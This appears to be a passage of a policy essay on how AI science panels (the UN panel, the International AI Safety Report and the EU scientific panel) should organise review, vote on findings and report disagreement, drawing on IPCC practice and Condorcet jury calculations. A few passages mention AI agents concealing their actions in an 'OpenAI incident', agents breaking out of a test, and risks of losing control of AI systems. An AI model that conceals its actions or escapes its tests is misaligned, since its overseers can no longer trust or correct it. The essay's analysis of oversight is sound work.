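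Under the IPCC's procedures, chapters already went through two formal reviews and at least one informal one, but an error can still get through all of them. Reviewers choose what to comment on, so thousands of comments on a volume do not guarantee that anyone has traced a particular date to its source. If a reviewer does query the date, the authors must reply but don't have to change the text. At the last stage, governments comment on the summary, so their review doesn't cover a sentence deep in a chapter.

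Review also matters more when a report relies on sources that have not been peer-reviewed. An analysis of 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 report, cited by the InterAcademy Council, found that peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the volume on impacts and 36% in the volume on limiting emissions. When a report uses a government paper or an industry report, the panel's reviewers may be the first independent people to check it. AI panels are often in that position because they rely heavily on company disclosures and unreviewed manuscripts.

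The damage to the science was limited. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined problems in the volume on impacts and concluded that the key findings of the 2007 assessment still stood. The InterAcademy Council found the process successful overall. The IPCC's reputation suffered out of proportion to the error, partly because the panel was slow to respond. The panel made its major decisions at annual meetings, so the council called for a small executive committee whose powers would include approving minor corrections between meetings.

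The council also criticized the IPCC for having no formal criteria for selecting authors, and it worried that chapters on particular regions sometimes overlooked leading experts who lived elsewhere. In five of the seven regional chapters of the 2007 report, no more than one contributing author came from outside the region.

Member states have since amended the IPCC's procedures several times, and the procedures now include many of the council's ideas. The IPCC has an executive committee and a protocol for investigating and correcting possible errors. Those who select authors must aim for a range of views, regions and experience, and report how far they succeeded. Regional chapters should draw on outside experts who can make an essential contribution. The leaders of each working group are to seek complete coverage of the text in every round of review, and to have other working groups cross-check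 passages that overlap with their subjects. A date for the loss of glaciers, for example, concerns both physical scientists and people who study water supplies.

The most useful lesson for an AI panel is probably to make someone responsible for checking each important number. A panel could list the 50 figures that ministers and journalists are most likely to repeat, and ask a named person to trace each one to its original source. This would take days, and it might do more to prevent an embarrassing mistake than adding a thousand volunteer reviewers.

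### Who reviewed the AI reports

Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the nominees of governments and international organisations, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The report lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists 30 civil society organisations, such as the Royal Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and about 70 people who reviewed the text informally.

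The group of reviewers is large for an annual report, but less independent than it looks. At least five of the civil society reviewers also had staff among the writers: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but people tend to be less critical of a colleague's draft.

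The companies can correct factual mistakes about their own systems, which few outsiders could do, but they also have an interest in how the report describes those systems. The writing team and the chair considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate", and Bengio and colleagues do not describe any review editor or monitor who checked their choices. The acknowledgements list the reviewers but not the changes they asked for, so readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI, for example, corrected a date or tried to soften a paragraph on risk.

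The UN Panel's July report had plenty of internal review. Bengio described the process at a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). The members divided into seven thematic groups, and every member could read every other group's drafts and attend its meetings. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a small editorial team that met weekly and was open to anyone on the panel. So a specialist in child safety could question a claim about economics long before publication.

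The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had only three months between their first meeting and the deadline for their July report, and their account of the process mentions no outside reviewers. They call the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so in effect they published a consultation draft. Bengio had told the General Assembly in June that they might set up a mechanism for consulting people beyond the panel. In the report's section on next steps, the panel promises structured consultations but sets no deadline for comments and does not commit to answering them.

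Some people reviewed the July report without an invitation. Tucker and colleagues criticised it for omitting how members settle disputes, and Salvaggio objected to its definition of AI. The IPCC would have replied to both in writing. The UN Panel could do the same by publishing the main criticisms, with its answers, when the next annual report comes out in May 2027. The ten months between the two reports are enough for an eight-week comment round on a new draft.

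Publishing before consulting has a drawback. Governments met in Geneva five days after the report came out and used it as their common scientific starting point. If the report contains a serious error, a correction in May 2027 will come too late for that discussion. Readers can tell from the word "preliminary" on the cover that the text may change, but not which findings are the least secure.

### The cost of delay

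The argument for skipping outside review is that AI changes during the review. The UN Panel reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which gives a rough measure of that change. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a delay of *t* months.

| Delay between draft and publication | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
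|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 25 months, as for IPCC Working Group II | 12 times | 76 times |

A draft might correctly report that AI agents can manage half-hour tasks. If review took six months, the true figure would be between 54 and 85 minutes by the time the report appeared. After 25 months the finding would be useless, so no AI panel could copy the whole IPCC sequence. An eight-week round would be feasible. The reported figure would be about 17 to 27% too low by the end of it, which will seldom change what a government should do, whereas a figure that was wrong from the start might.

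Many findings also go out of date more slowly than this one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems still perform worse in less widely used languages and that the gap is not narrowing. That finding would lose little accuracy during a few months of review. Authors can keep faster-moving findings accurate for longer by reporting the trend along with the latest value. The trend "doubling every four to seven months" stays right for as long as it holds, even though the value "half an hour" will be wrong by spring.

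Another way to save time is to let authors add evidence after the reviewers have finished. The IPCC accepted papers for the Sixth Assessment Report until one to three months before the final draft. For Working Group II, experts last saw the text in January 2021, and governments received the final draft in October. Papers from the months between could enter the report without any outside expert seeing how the authors used them. An AI panel could reduce that risk by allowing late updates to existing figures, but not new claims. It should also keep its outline flexible. The InterAcademy Council warned that when governments settle an outline very early, authors struggle to fit in later scientific advances.

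Panels can also publish shorter documents more often, such as the International AI Safety Report's Key Updates and the UN Panel's thematic briefs. UN Transcripts records that at the June briefing, the European Union asked how the panel would respond to developments between annual reports and suggested briefs on nine subjects, from labour markets to cybersecurity. Panel members were already attending two or three meetings a week, so nine briefs a year would leave them little time to check one another's work and even less to answer outsiders.

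The IPCC's short reports, called Technical Papers, need only four weeks of comment from experts and governments together, and then another four from governments. But the IPCC restricts them to material from its earlier reports, which have already gone through full review. This makes them a less helpful model for a brief on something no earlier report has assessed, such as agents that broke out of a test last month. The confidential review that the InterAcademy Council used in 2010 would suit such a brief better. A dozen independent readers and two monitors could finish it in two or three weeks. The panel could keep open review with published replies for its annual report.

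Staged publication is another compromise. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that working groups publish each report as a preliminary draft as soon as they approved it, then finalize it after consulting the main expert committee. Governments would get the specialists' findings at once, and anyone could point out mistakes before the report became final. Readers could also compare the two versions to see what the committee had changed, which would help those who want to know where the experts disagree.

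If working groups published drafts before the committee reviewed them, the drafts would get the headlines. If a group announced that AI agents could do a week's work and the committee later cut this to a day, many people would remember the first figure. Four groups each reporting twice a year would also give outside reviewers eight drafts to read before the annual report, plus any special reports. Staged publication seems worthwhile for urgent subjects if the panel marks which claims only the working group has checked. For slower-moving subjects, governments lose little by waiting for the final version.

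### Leaks, lobbying and confidential evidence

The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential during review because they may still contain errors and will change. Pearce says the drafts are protected by a password and a box that reviewers tick to promise not to distribute the text. Because registration is open, the IPCC is trusting many strangers, some of whom dislike it. A leak would be more serious for an AI panel, since a draft might describe an unfixed security flaw or contain a judgment that affects a company's share price. One advantage of staged publication is that a public draft can't leak, but the panel would have to remove anything dangerous before publishing it.

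Lobbying is harder to prevent because it looks much like ordinary review. A company that asks for "may" instead of "will" could be defending its sales, pointing out that the evidence is thin, or both. The best protection is probably to publish the request. IPCC reviewers know in advance that their comments will appear under their names, so a government or company that wants to weaken a finding has to give a reason it can defend publicly. The International AI Safety Report could publish its 18 industry reviewers' comments after the report itself, which would avoid delaying it. Some companies would then tell the writers less, but the writers could agree not to publish technical details that would help an attacker.

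The risk is less visible inside the UN Panel. At the June briefing, the European Union asked what stops organisations that employ panel members from seeing the panel's internal deliberations. It also asked how the panel avoids bias in its informal contacts with outside experts. Formal review would help with the second problem by putting comments in a published file that anyone can inspect, unlike a phone call to a member.

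Reviewers cannot judge a finding based on confidential evidence unless they can see that evidence. The IPCC allows authors to use unpublished material only if they can justify it and reviewers can obtain it on request during the review. An AI panel could similarly let a few reviewers without ties to the industry read a company's unpublished test results under a duty of secrecy. They could check whether the results support the draft's finding, though nobody else could. If the company refused, the panel could omit the finding or publish it with a note that no independent reviewer had seen the evidence.

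## Consensus, majority and supermajority as rules for adopting findings

After reviewers comment and the authors revise, the members must decide which findings stay in the report. They can err by publishing a false claim or by leaving out a true one. A stricter decision rule makes false claims rarer but omissions more common.

In the hypothetical panel of ten, a simple majority requires six votes and a two-thirds majority requires seven. The eight members who accept the sentence about AI agents could adopt it under either rule. Under unanimity, either Osei or Lind could block it alone. Whether a single member should have that power depends on how reliable the members are, how often they make the same mistakes, and whether a false claim or an omission would do governments more harm.

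### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a result in 1785 that is still the usual starting point for comparing these rules. The *Condorcet jury theorem* makes four assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Each member picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half.
- Members judge independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
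- Members vote for the answer they believe.

For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. With three members and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, somewhat more often than one member alone. As the panel grows, this probability rises towards certainty.

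If *p* is below one half, the same formula implies that adding members makes the panel more likely to be wrong. This may be the case when AI experts predict what agents will be able to do in 2030, since it isn't obvious that they are right more than half the time.

### A panel of 41 members

Suppose a panel has 41 members, one more than the UN Panel, so that a simple majority vote can't end in a tie. If each member judges a claim correctly with probability 0.6, each supports a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4.

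| Rule | Votes needed | Chance of affirming a true claim | Chance of affirming a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 14 | 99.98% | 82.2% |
| Simple majority | 21 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Two thirds | 28 | 17.8% | 0.02% |
| Unanimity | 41 | about 1 in 1.2 billion | about 1 in 20 quadrillion |

With a simple majority, the panel adopts about one in ten false claims and rejects about one in ten true ones. The two-thirds rule keeps out nearly every false claim but also 82% of the true ones, and under unanimity the panel would publish nothing.

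A bigger panel would find the two-thirds rule even harder to satisfy, because on average only 60% of members support a true claim, and the actual share usually gets closer to 60% as the panel grows. On easier questions, where each member is right 80% of the time, a 41-member panel would affirm 98% of true claims under the same rule. A supermajority rule therefore works well where the science is fairly clear but leaves the report with very few findings where the science is hard.

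Real panels adopt unanimous texts quite often, so their members don't behave like 41 people voting independently. They talk to each other, reword sentences until nobody objects, and have read many of the same things.

### When members rely on the same sources

When 40 people reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, they may all be making the same mistake. Ressa, the UN Panel's co-chair, presented agreement as a sign of strength when she told governments in June that scientists from every region "looked at the evidence and arrived at the same place".

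The UN Panel's members share important sources. According to an automatic transcript of the June meeting, the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa said that the panel had relied on the synthesis of AI's impacts and risks in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN Panel's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from AI developers or organisations close to them, even though the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems. Members who trained in the same discipline may also overlook the same flaw in a study.

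A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose the shared evidence points the right way 75% of the time, and each member then judges correctly with probability 0.7. The other 25% of the time the evidence is misleading, and that probability falls to 0.3. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6), so testing the members one at a time would not reveal the change.

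| Rule | Chance of affirming a true claim | Chance of affirming a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 83.4% | 50.1% |
| Simple majority | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| Two thirds | 49.9% | 16.6% |
| Unanimity | about 1 in 3 million | about 1 in 9 million |

The majority is now wrong a quarter of the time, and adding members can't fix this because the same evidence would mislead them too. Under the two-thirds rule, false claims now pass about one time in six instead of one time in 4,300.

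Large margins are also weaker evidence when members share sources. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the vote, and members support it 28 to 13. If their errors are independent, the vote raises that probability to 99.8%. If they share sources as in the second example, it rises to only 75%, and even a unanimous vote couldn't raise it further.

A panel that wants to be more reliable should seek different kinds of evidence before seeking more votes. One careful test by people with no connection to a developer may improve its findings more than adding ten members who have all read the developer's own report.

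### How unanimity can distort votes

Condorcet assumed that people vote for what they believe, but in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a rational juror might not do so under a unanimity rule. Their model implies that requiring every vote to convict can make wrongful convictions more likely than a majority rule would, even though the requirement seems to protect the innocent.

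In the panel of ten, adopting a finding corresponds to convicting a defendant. Suppose that the finding is as likely to be true as false, that adopting a false finding is as bad as rejecting a true one, and that each member's own reading of the evidence is right with probability 0.6. Lind's reading is unfavourable. Under unanimity, her vote makes a difference only if the other nine all vote yes. If they are voting on their own readings, there are nine favourable readings and one unfavourable, so the odds that the finding is true are 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. She should therefore vote yes despite her doubts.

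The other nine can reason in the same way. Once they do, a yes vote no longer reliably indicates a favourable reading, so nine yes votes are weaker evidence for Lind. The process settles when a member with an unfavourable reading votes yes about 80% of the time. The ten then adopt a false finding 27% of the time and a true one 43% of the time. Unanimity does worse on both counts than a rule requiring only six votes, under which members voting on their own readings would adopt a false finding 17% of the time and a true one 63% of the time. In a very large panel, the rates under unanimity would settle near 30% and 44%, while a simple majority would almost certainly be right.

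Few scientists would calculate these odds, but a milder version of the reasoning is common. A member who alone doubts a finding may conclude that her nine capable colleagues saw something she missed, and drop her objection. Readers then see ten endorsements, some of which are based only on the other members' agreement.

Panel members, however, can talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) develops this reply by letting jurors hold a non-binding straw poll first. If the ten members all want to adopt the finding when the evidence favours it, they have good reason to report their readings honestly. If the straw poll then goes seven to three in favour, all ten know that the balance of evidence is favourable and can vote yes. Unanimity after an honest discussion can therefore be as accurate as a majority vote.

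A straw poll is more likely to be honest if members have similar standards of proof. A member who thinks false alarms would do terrible damage may hide his view that the evidence supports a warning, since revealing it would help the others reach a decision he doesn't want. Members who worry most about catastrophe are tempted to hide their doubts. The UN Panel includes both technology executives and people who have warned about AI for years, so an honest straw poll isn't guaranteed.

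*Deliberative Voting* (Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv, 2007) extends this argument with a model in which members can talk freely before they vote. In the model, every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same set of outcomes. If members agree on a decision during the discussion and all vote for it, one member who switches her vote cannot change the result under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. Under unanimity she can block the decision, so unanimity rules out some outcomes that the other rules allow.

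The result describes what can happen when members behave strategically and does not predict what a given panel will do. Still, it suggests that the choice between a 51% and a 67% threshold may matter less than how well members share what they know. Whether to require unanimity remains important because unanimity gives each member a veto.

Both sides in this debate also assume that the question is fixed, as it is for a jury deciding between guilty and not guilty. A scientific panel can reword the finding it is voting on. If Osei objects to "will", the others can offer "may", and all ten can then vote for a sentence that is true but gives a minister very little information. Consensus drafting probably produces more weak sentences like this than false ones.

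### Warnings about severe risks

If a panel fails to adopt a finding, its report leaves the matter out. Leaving out a warning about a severe risk can be worse than neutral, because a government may take the omission as reassurance.

In the example with 41 independent members, moving from a two-thirds rule to a simple majority lets the panel issue about 73 more of every 100 true warnings, but also about 10 more of every 100 false ones. If a warning is as likely to be true as false, the two-thirds rule is better only when a false alarm does more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a missed warning. If only one in ten such warnings is true, a simple majority is better once a missed warning does about 1.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one in a hundred is true, the missed warning must do 13 times as much harm. Losing control of a widely used AI system could plausibly do far more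 than 13 times as much harm as taking unnecessary precautions.

A simple majority may be too weak a test for warnings about unlikely dangers. If only one in a hundred such warnings is true, a warning that wins a simple majority still has only a 9% chance of being true, compared with 89% for one that wins two thirds. A panel that issued every warning with majority support would usually be wrong about these dangers, and ministers might stop listening before a correct warning came. A 9% chance of catastrophe may well justify action, but a report that stated the warning as a plain finding would mislead readers about the odds.

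Members can avoid this problem by seeking agreement on something weaker than the claim that the danger is real. Osei and Lind might refuse to endorse "AI agents will escape human control" but accept that the possibility is serious enough for governments to prepare for. They might also accept a sentence reporting how many of their colleagues hold the stronger view.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did something similar in its September brief on the OpenAI incident. According to the panel's press release, the brief does not predict severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. People who disagree about the probability can accept that wording, and it prevents readers from taking the lack of a forecast as reassurance.

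The level of agreement a panel should require for a warning depends on how it words the warning and what governments are likely to do in response. A recommendation to shut down an industry would need very strong support, but the panel needs much less to call for attention to a danger that a third of its experts take seriously, as long as it states that proportion.

### The UN Panel's "broad consensus"

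In the disclaimer to its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims only "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

A panel whose members agreed on nearly everything could still need that disclaimer. Suppose the report contained 100 findings and each member accepted each one with 95% probability, independently of the rest. The chance that a given member accepted all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The same disclaimer would also fit a report in which 15 of the 40 members rejected the most important finding.

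Ressa has described a stricter standard. At the press conference on 1 July, she said of the report's content, "It is the minimum we all agree on", according to the UN's automatic transcript. She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She had used the same phrase twelve days earlier at the General Assembly, where she said much the same and added that consensus "has a cost".

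Taken literally, Ressa's phrase "the minimum we all agree on" means unanimity, which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer or with the "broad scientific consensus" in The National's paraphrase of her. She was speaking to reporters from an airport, so it would be unfair to treat her remark as a rule of procedure. Without a written rule, though, readers have few other descriptions of the threshold.

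Whether a panel requires true unanimity or only broad consensus affects how governments should interpret the word "floor". Under true unanimity, even the least worried member accepts every warning in the report, and most members are probably more worried than it suggests. Under broad consensus, some members may have thought a warning too strong but failed to persuade the others, in which case the report goes beyond the minimum that all members accept. Moving towards the centre also removes strong claims about AI's benefits, so a cautious report may understate those as well.

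Time pressure probably influenced the outcome too. Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. She told the General Assembly that they had agreed easily on "the overwhelming majority of issues" but had also had "moments of hair-tearing frustration". Under a fixed deadline, dropping a hard issue is often the quickest way to settle it, and the members have not listed what they dropped.

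At the same briefing, Ressa said that any member can challenge wording, add evidence or register that they cannot support a formulation, "and that dissent stays visible". She may have meant visible to other members. Tucker and colleagues criticised the published report for smoothing over disagreement and mentioning it only in the general disclaimer. If members have registered objections to particular sentences, the panel already has most of the information it needs to tell readers how much support each finding had.

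### Voting in the EU's scientific panel

The EU has set explicit voting thresholds for two powers of the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 experts, who serve two-year terms and advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The experts can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. An alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. The Commission says it set this threshold because an alert may have implications for the company that provides the model. Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must process it and decide whether to take measures, such as demanding information from the company.

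The experts can also ask for a company's documents when they need them for a task. The rapporteur, the expert in charge of the task, makes the request, and at least one third of the members must authorise it, which is 20 on a panel of 60. The AI Office then checks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it.

The EU requires more support for an accusation than for an inquiry, and the jury calculations support this distinction. With 41 independent members, a one-third rule would let through 82% of groundless suspicions but miss almost no real ones. A groundless request for documents wastes some time and exposes some confidential information to a few experts, whereas a groundless alert could damage a company, although the AI Office's own review limits this risk. Morse and colleagues proposed similarly graded thresholds for the UN, with two thirds for working-group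 reports and consensus among the experts for the annual report.

An AI panel that writes assessments could copy the principle. One third of members might be enough to put a subject on the agenda or commission an outside check of a company's claim. A simple majority might be enough for a preliminary warning, but the panel might need stronger support to call something an established finding.

The EU regulation requires a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so each absence has the same effect as a vote against the alert. If 15 of 60 experts miss the vote, an alert needs 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%, which is stricter than a two-thirds majority of those voting. Experts with full-time jobs elsewhere will often be absent.

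Under the silence procedure, by contrast, a text is adopted unless someone objects, so an expert who never opened the email counts as agreeing. Adoption is formally unanimous but may require very little actual support.

Other panels count only the members who take part. *Chapter III Operation of the Panel*, which sets the voting rules for a different EU expert panel, requires at least four members to vote, including the chair or vice-chair. A simple majority decides, and whoever is chairing breaks a tie. Two members could therefore carry a decision if one of them was chairing. This allows quick decisions, but readers told only that "the panel decided" would assume broader support.

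### Sequential and simultaneous votes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advisory votes on questions about drugs and medical devices. Members once voted one after another, but the FDA later changed to simultaneous voting so that they would vote without knowing how their colleagues had voted.

The order of voting can matter a great deal. In the example of the 41 members, each has an independent reading of the evidence that is right 60% of the time. Suppose they vote aloud in turn, and each treats the earlier votes as evidence. If the first two vote yes, the third should vote yes even if her own reading is unfavourable, because their two favourable readings outweigh it. The fourth member learns nothing from her vote, because she would have voted yes either way, so he faces the same choice and also votes yes, as does every member after him.

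If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two members are in the same position. Eventually a pair agrees and the rest follow. The outcome is right if that pair is right, and the probability of that is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. If the same people voted simultaneously, the majority would be right 90% of the time. The sequential vote would also look far more convincing, since it might end 41 to 0, while the simultaneous vote would typically be about 25 to 16.

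Members of a real committee have usually discussed the evidence before voting, so they know more about each other's reasons than this example assumes, and a real sequence of votes would lose less information. But real members also defer to seniority, and some may fear being seen to dissent. A chair who asks a Turing Award winner for his opinion first, and then goes round the table, will learn less from the others than one who collects written votes.

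Members of an AI panel could vote privately on each contested finding before discussing it and vote again afterwards, with everyone voting at the same time in each round. This would be one of the easiest improvements for a panel to make. The first vote would preserve members' independent judgments, and the discussion would still let them pool what they know. If the vote moved from 22–18 to 36–4, the panel could ask what had changed people's minds. New evidence would be a better reason for the shift than a persuasive speech by the co-chair.

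### What a majority report should disclose about its votes

A panel that publishes findings over members' objections should at least state its decision rule and report the vote count. A one-line statement such as "Adopted by 28 of 40 members, with nine against and three abstaining" gives a minister much more information than "broad consensus".

To interpret a vote count, readers need to know whether the threshold applied to all members or only to those voting, and how many were absent or did not vote because of a conflict of interest. They also need the exact sentence that members voted on, since eight people may support a sentence that says "may" when only five would support one that says "will". If members voted after a discussion, the panel should also say whether they voted simultaneously and, ideally, give the result of any earlier ballot.

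Panels should also publish important claims that won a majority but missed the threshold. This matters most under a two-thirds rule. In the first example with 41 members, a true claim wins at least 21 votes but fewer than 28 about 73% of the time. If the panel drops these claims, its report will omit most of what its members correctly believe about hard questions. A short list of the claims that fell short, with the votes for each, would let governments see them without mistaking them for established findings.

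Publishing vote counts may lead journalists to report a 21–19 vote as though it were an election, and may encourage members to form voting blocs. A count can also give a false sense of precision when most members have relied on the same company's data. The report should therefore list, beside each vote on a contested finding, the main evidence for that finding and whether anyone outside the company that produced it has checked it.

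Voting on every sentence would be impractical for the UN Panel's 40 members, who have other jobs. The Panel could instead vote only on the executive summary's main findings and on any other finding for which a few members request a vote. If nobody requests a vote on a finding, the Panel could state that in the report. This is a weaker claim than unanimity, but readers would know exactly what it means.

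## Describing disagreement inside the report

A vote count shows how many members accepted a sentence, but readers also need to know what the others believe and why. Dissenting members can explain this in a separate minority opinion. The panel can also describe the disagreement in the main text, where more people will read it. The right wording depends on what the members disagree about.

### Facts, models, definitions and values

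When experts disagree about facts, meaning questions that observation could settle, the writers should first check that both sides measured the same thing. The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contrasts American data, in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, with Danish data that show almost no effect. The panel takes this as evidence that AI has different effects under different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, so the difference may be between young workers and the whole workforce rather than between the two countries.

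Experts can also agree on the facts but interpret them using different models. Conditional wording helps because someone who expects AI progress to stall can still accept the sentence "If the trend of the past six years holds, AI systems will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030." The panel can then report separately how many members expect the trend to hold.

When a definition is disputed, the panel should print the rival versions and note which findings would change. Salvaggio, who disputes the UN Panel's definition of AI, points out that the OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", that the OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, and that the UN Panel's definition doesn't mention objectives at all. The choice of definition affects findings such as the UN Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users. Salvaggio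 objects that developers strengthened this tendency through training and that executives chose to release the product. Seeing the statement written both ways would help a minister more than a count of the members who prefer each definition.

Words such as "adequate" and "acceptable" often obscure disagreements about values. Two members could both estimate a 20% chance that a safeguard fails, yet one might call it adequate and the other reckless. A panel that doesn't make recommendations should report the 20% estimate and tell governments that its members disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

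### Calibrated language at the IPCC

*Calibrated language* is a fixed set of words that each stand for a stated degree of confidence or range of probability. In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the working groups on physical science and on impacts sometimes interpreted the scales for these words differently, and the group on limiting emissions described only the evidence and the level of agreement. All three groups agreed on common rules at a meeting in California in July 2010. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out those rules.

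*Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a page from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), describes two scales for IPCC authors. One uses words to describe confidence in a finding, and the other gives the probability of an outcome.

To choose a confidence level, authors rate the evidence on a three-point scale from limited to robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate how much the scientific literature agrees, from low to high. Confidence rises with both ratings, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. According to an IPCC text reproduced by GreenFacts, evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of evidence are consistent.

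Under the guidance, authors should report the two ratings together, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement". The pair is more informative than the confidence level alone, because "medium confidence" could mean that scientists have plenty of data but still disagree, or that they mostly agree but have little data. A government can pay for more data, but that may not resolve the disagreement.

For probabilities, the IPCC's main terms are:

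| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can base these probabilities on statistics, on models or on the views of experts.

The terms are easy to misread, especially for severe risks. A 30% chance of losing control of a widely used AI system would count as "unlikely", and a 9% chance as "very unlikely". Both terms would be correct but would reassure a minister who ought to be alarmed. Readers can also confuse the confidence and likelihood scales. When authors have high confidence that something is unlikely, a hurried reader may remember only "high". Not all IPCC authors know the rules well, though physical scientists tend to be more familiar with them than authors from other disciplines.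 Few ministers will have read them. Printing the number beside the word, as in "unlikely (10–30%)", would prevent much of the confusion.

An AI panel would benefit from adopting these scales. Bengio and colleagues call everything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration by 2030 "plausible", and add that experts have little consensus on which course is most likely. With a fixed scale, they would have had to either distinguish a 5% possibility from a 50% one or say that they could not.

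But calibrated language is a poor way to describe a split within the panel. "Agreement" on the IPCC's confidence scale means agreement within the scientific literature, not among the authors. The authors also have to settle on one label. In the hypothetical panel of ten, eight members might have high confidence in the sentence about AI agents while Osei and Lind have low confidence. They could easily compromise on "medium confidence", even though none of them holds that view.

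### Rival interpretations with their support

When members can't agree on a label, they can print both readings of the evidence. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances and other exposures cause cancer, allows this in the preamble to its *Monographs*. Its expert groups may present alternative interpretations and indicate how much support each one has.

In September, the UN Panel set out two readings of the OpenAI incident but did not indicate how many members preferred each. It called poor cybersecurity the "default interpretation", which could mean that 35 of the 40 members favoured it over the more serious reading about training, or that the two were about equally popular and this one was less alarming.

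The panel should indicate how much support each view has, because two views described at equal length look equally common. If the report only contrasts "some members" with "others," a reader may picture an even split when the actual split was 39 to 1. Giving the numbers prevents this and lets the panel include a rare view without exaggerating its support.

The panel should also state what evidence would help decide between the interpretations. In the OpenAI case, the graver reading would be strengthened if agents still concealed what they were doing after companies fixed the basic security failures, while the default reading would be more plausible if the concealment stopped. Governments could then ask companies for that evidence, and the panel could return to the question in its next report.

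### Expert elicitation

In *expert elicitation*, organisers follow a structured procedure to collect each expert's own estimates separately. The experts don't have to agree on anything except the question. One common variant, the Delphi method, works roughly like this:

1. The organisers write a precise question with a deadline, such as "Will an AI agent keep running for a week against its developer's attempts to shut it down, before 2031?"
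2. Each expert privately writes down a probability and the main reasons for it.
3. The organisers send everyone the estimates and reasons without names.
4. The experts privately revise their estimates or keep them, and the organisers may repeat the exchange.
5. The organisers publish the final estimates as a spread, usually with the median, which has half the estimates on either side of it.

Senior members have less influence than they would in a meeting because nobody knows which estimate is theirs. Members can also change their estimates after reading a good argument without having to back down in public.

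Both AI reports already use results from such exercises, though the estimates come from outside forecasters, not the reports' own members. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on whether AI could soon speed up its own development. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting skills. These figures are much more informative than "experts disagree". Most people in both groups think such a speed-up is improbable, but few governments would ignore even an 8% chance of it.

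The same study helps explain the disagreement. Forecasters also considered a future in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, and their estimates rose to 18%. Bengio and colleagues don't specify which group this was, but only the superforecasters' estimate was below 18% to begin with. A forecaster who held both views, 8% overall and 18% if AI gets that good, would have to think it no more than 44% likely that AI will get that good (0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44). Medians come from different people, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many superforecasters doubt AI will become that good at research, and also doubt that such skills would speed up progress very much.

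The UN Panel cites a large elicitation on AI and economic growth in which the organisers analysed the source of the disagreement. They asked for forecasts under several scenarios for AI progress and then divided the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

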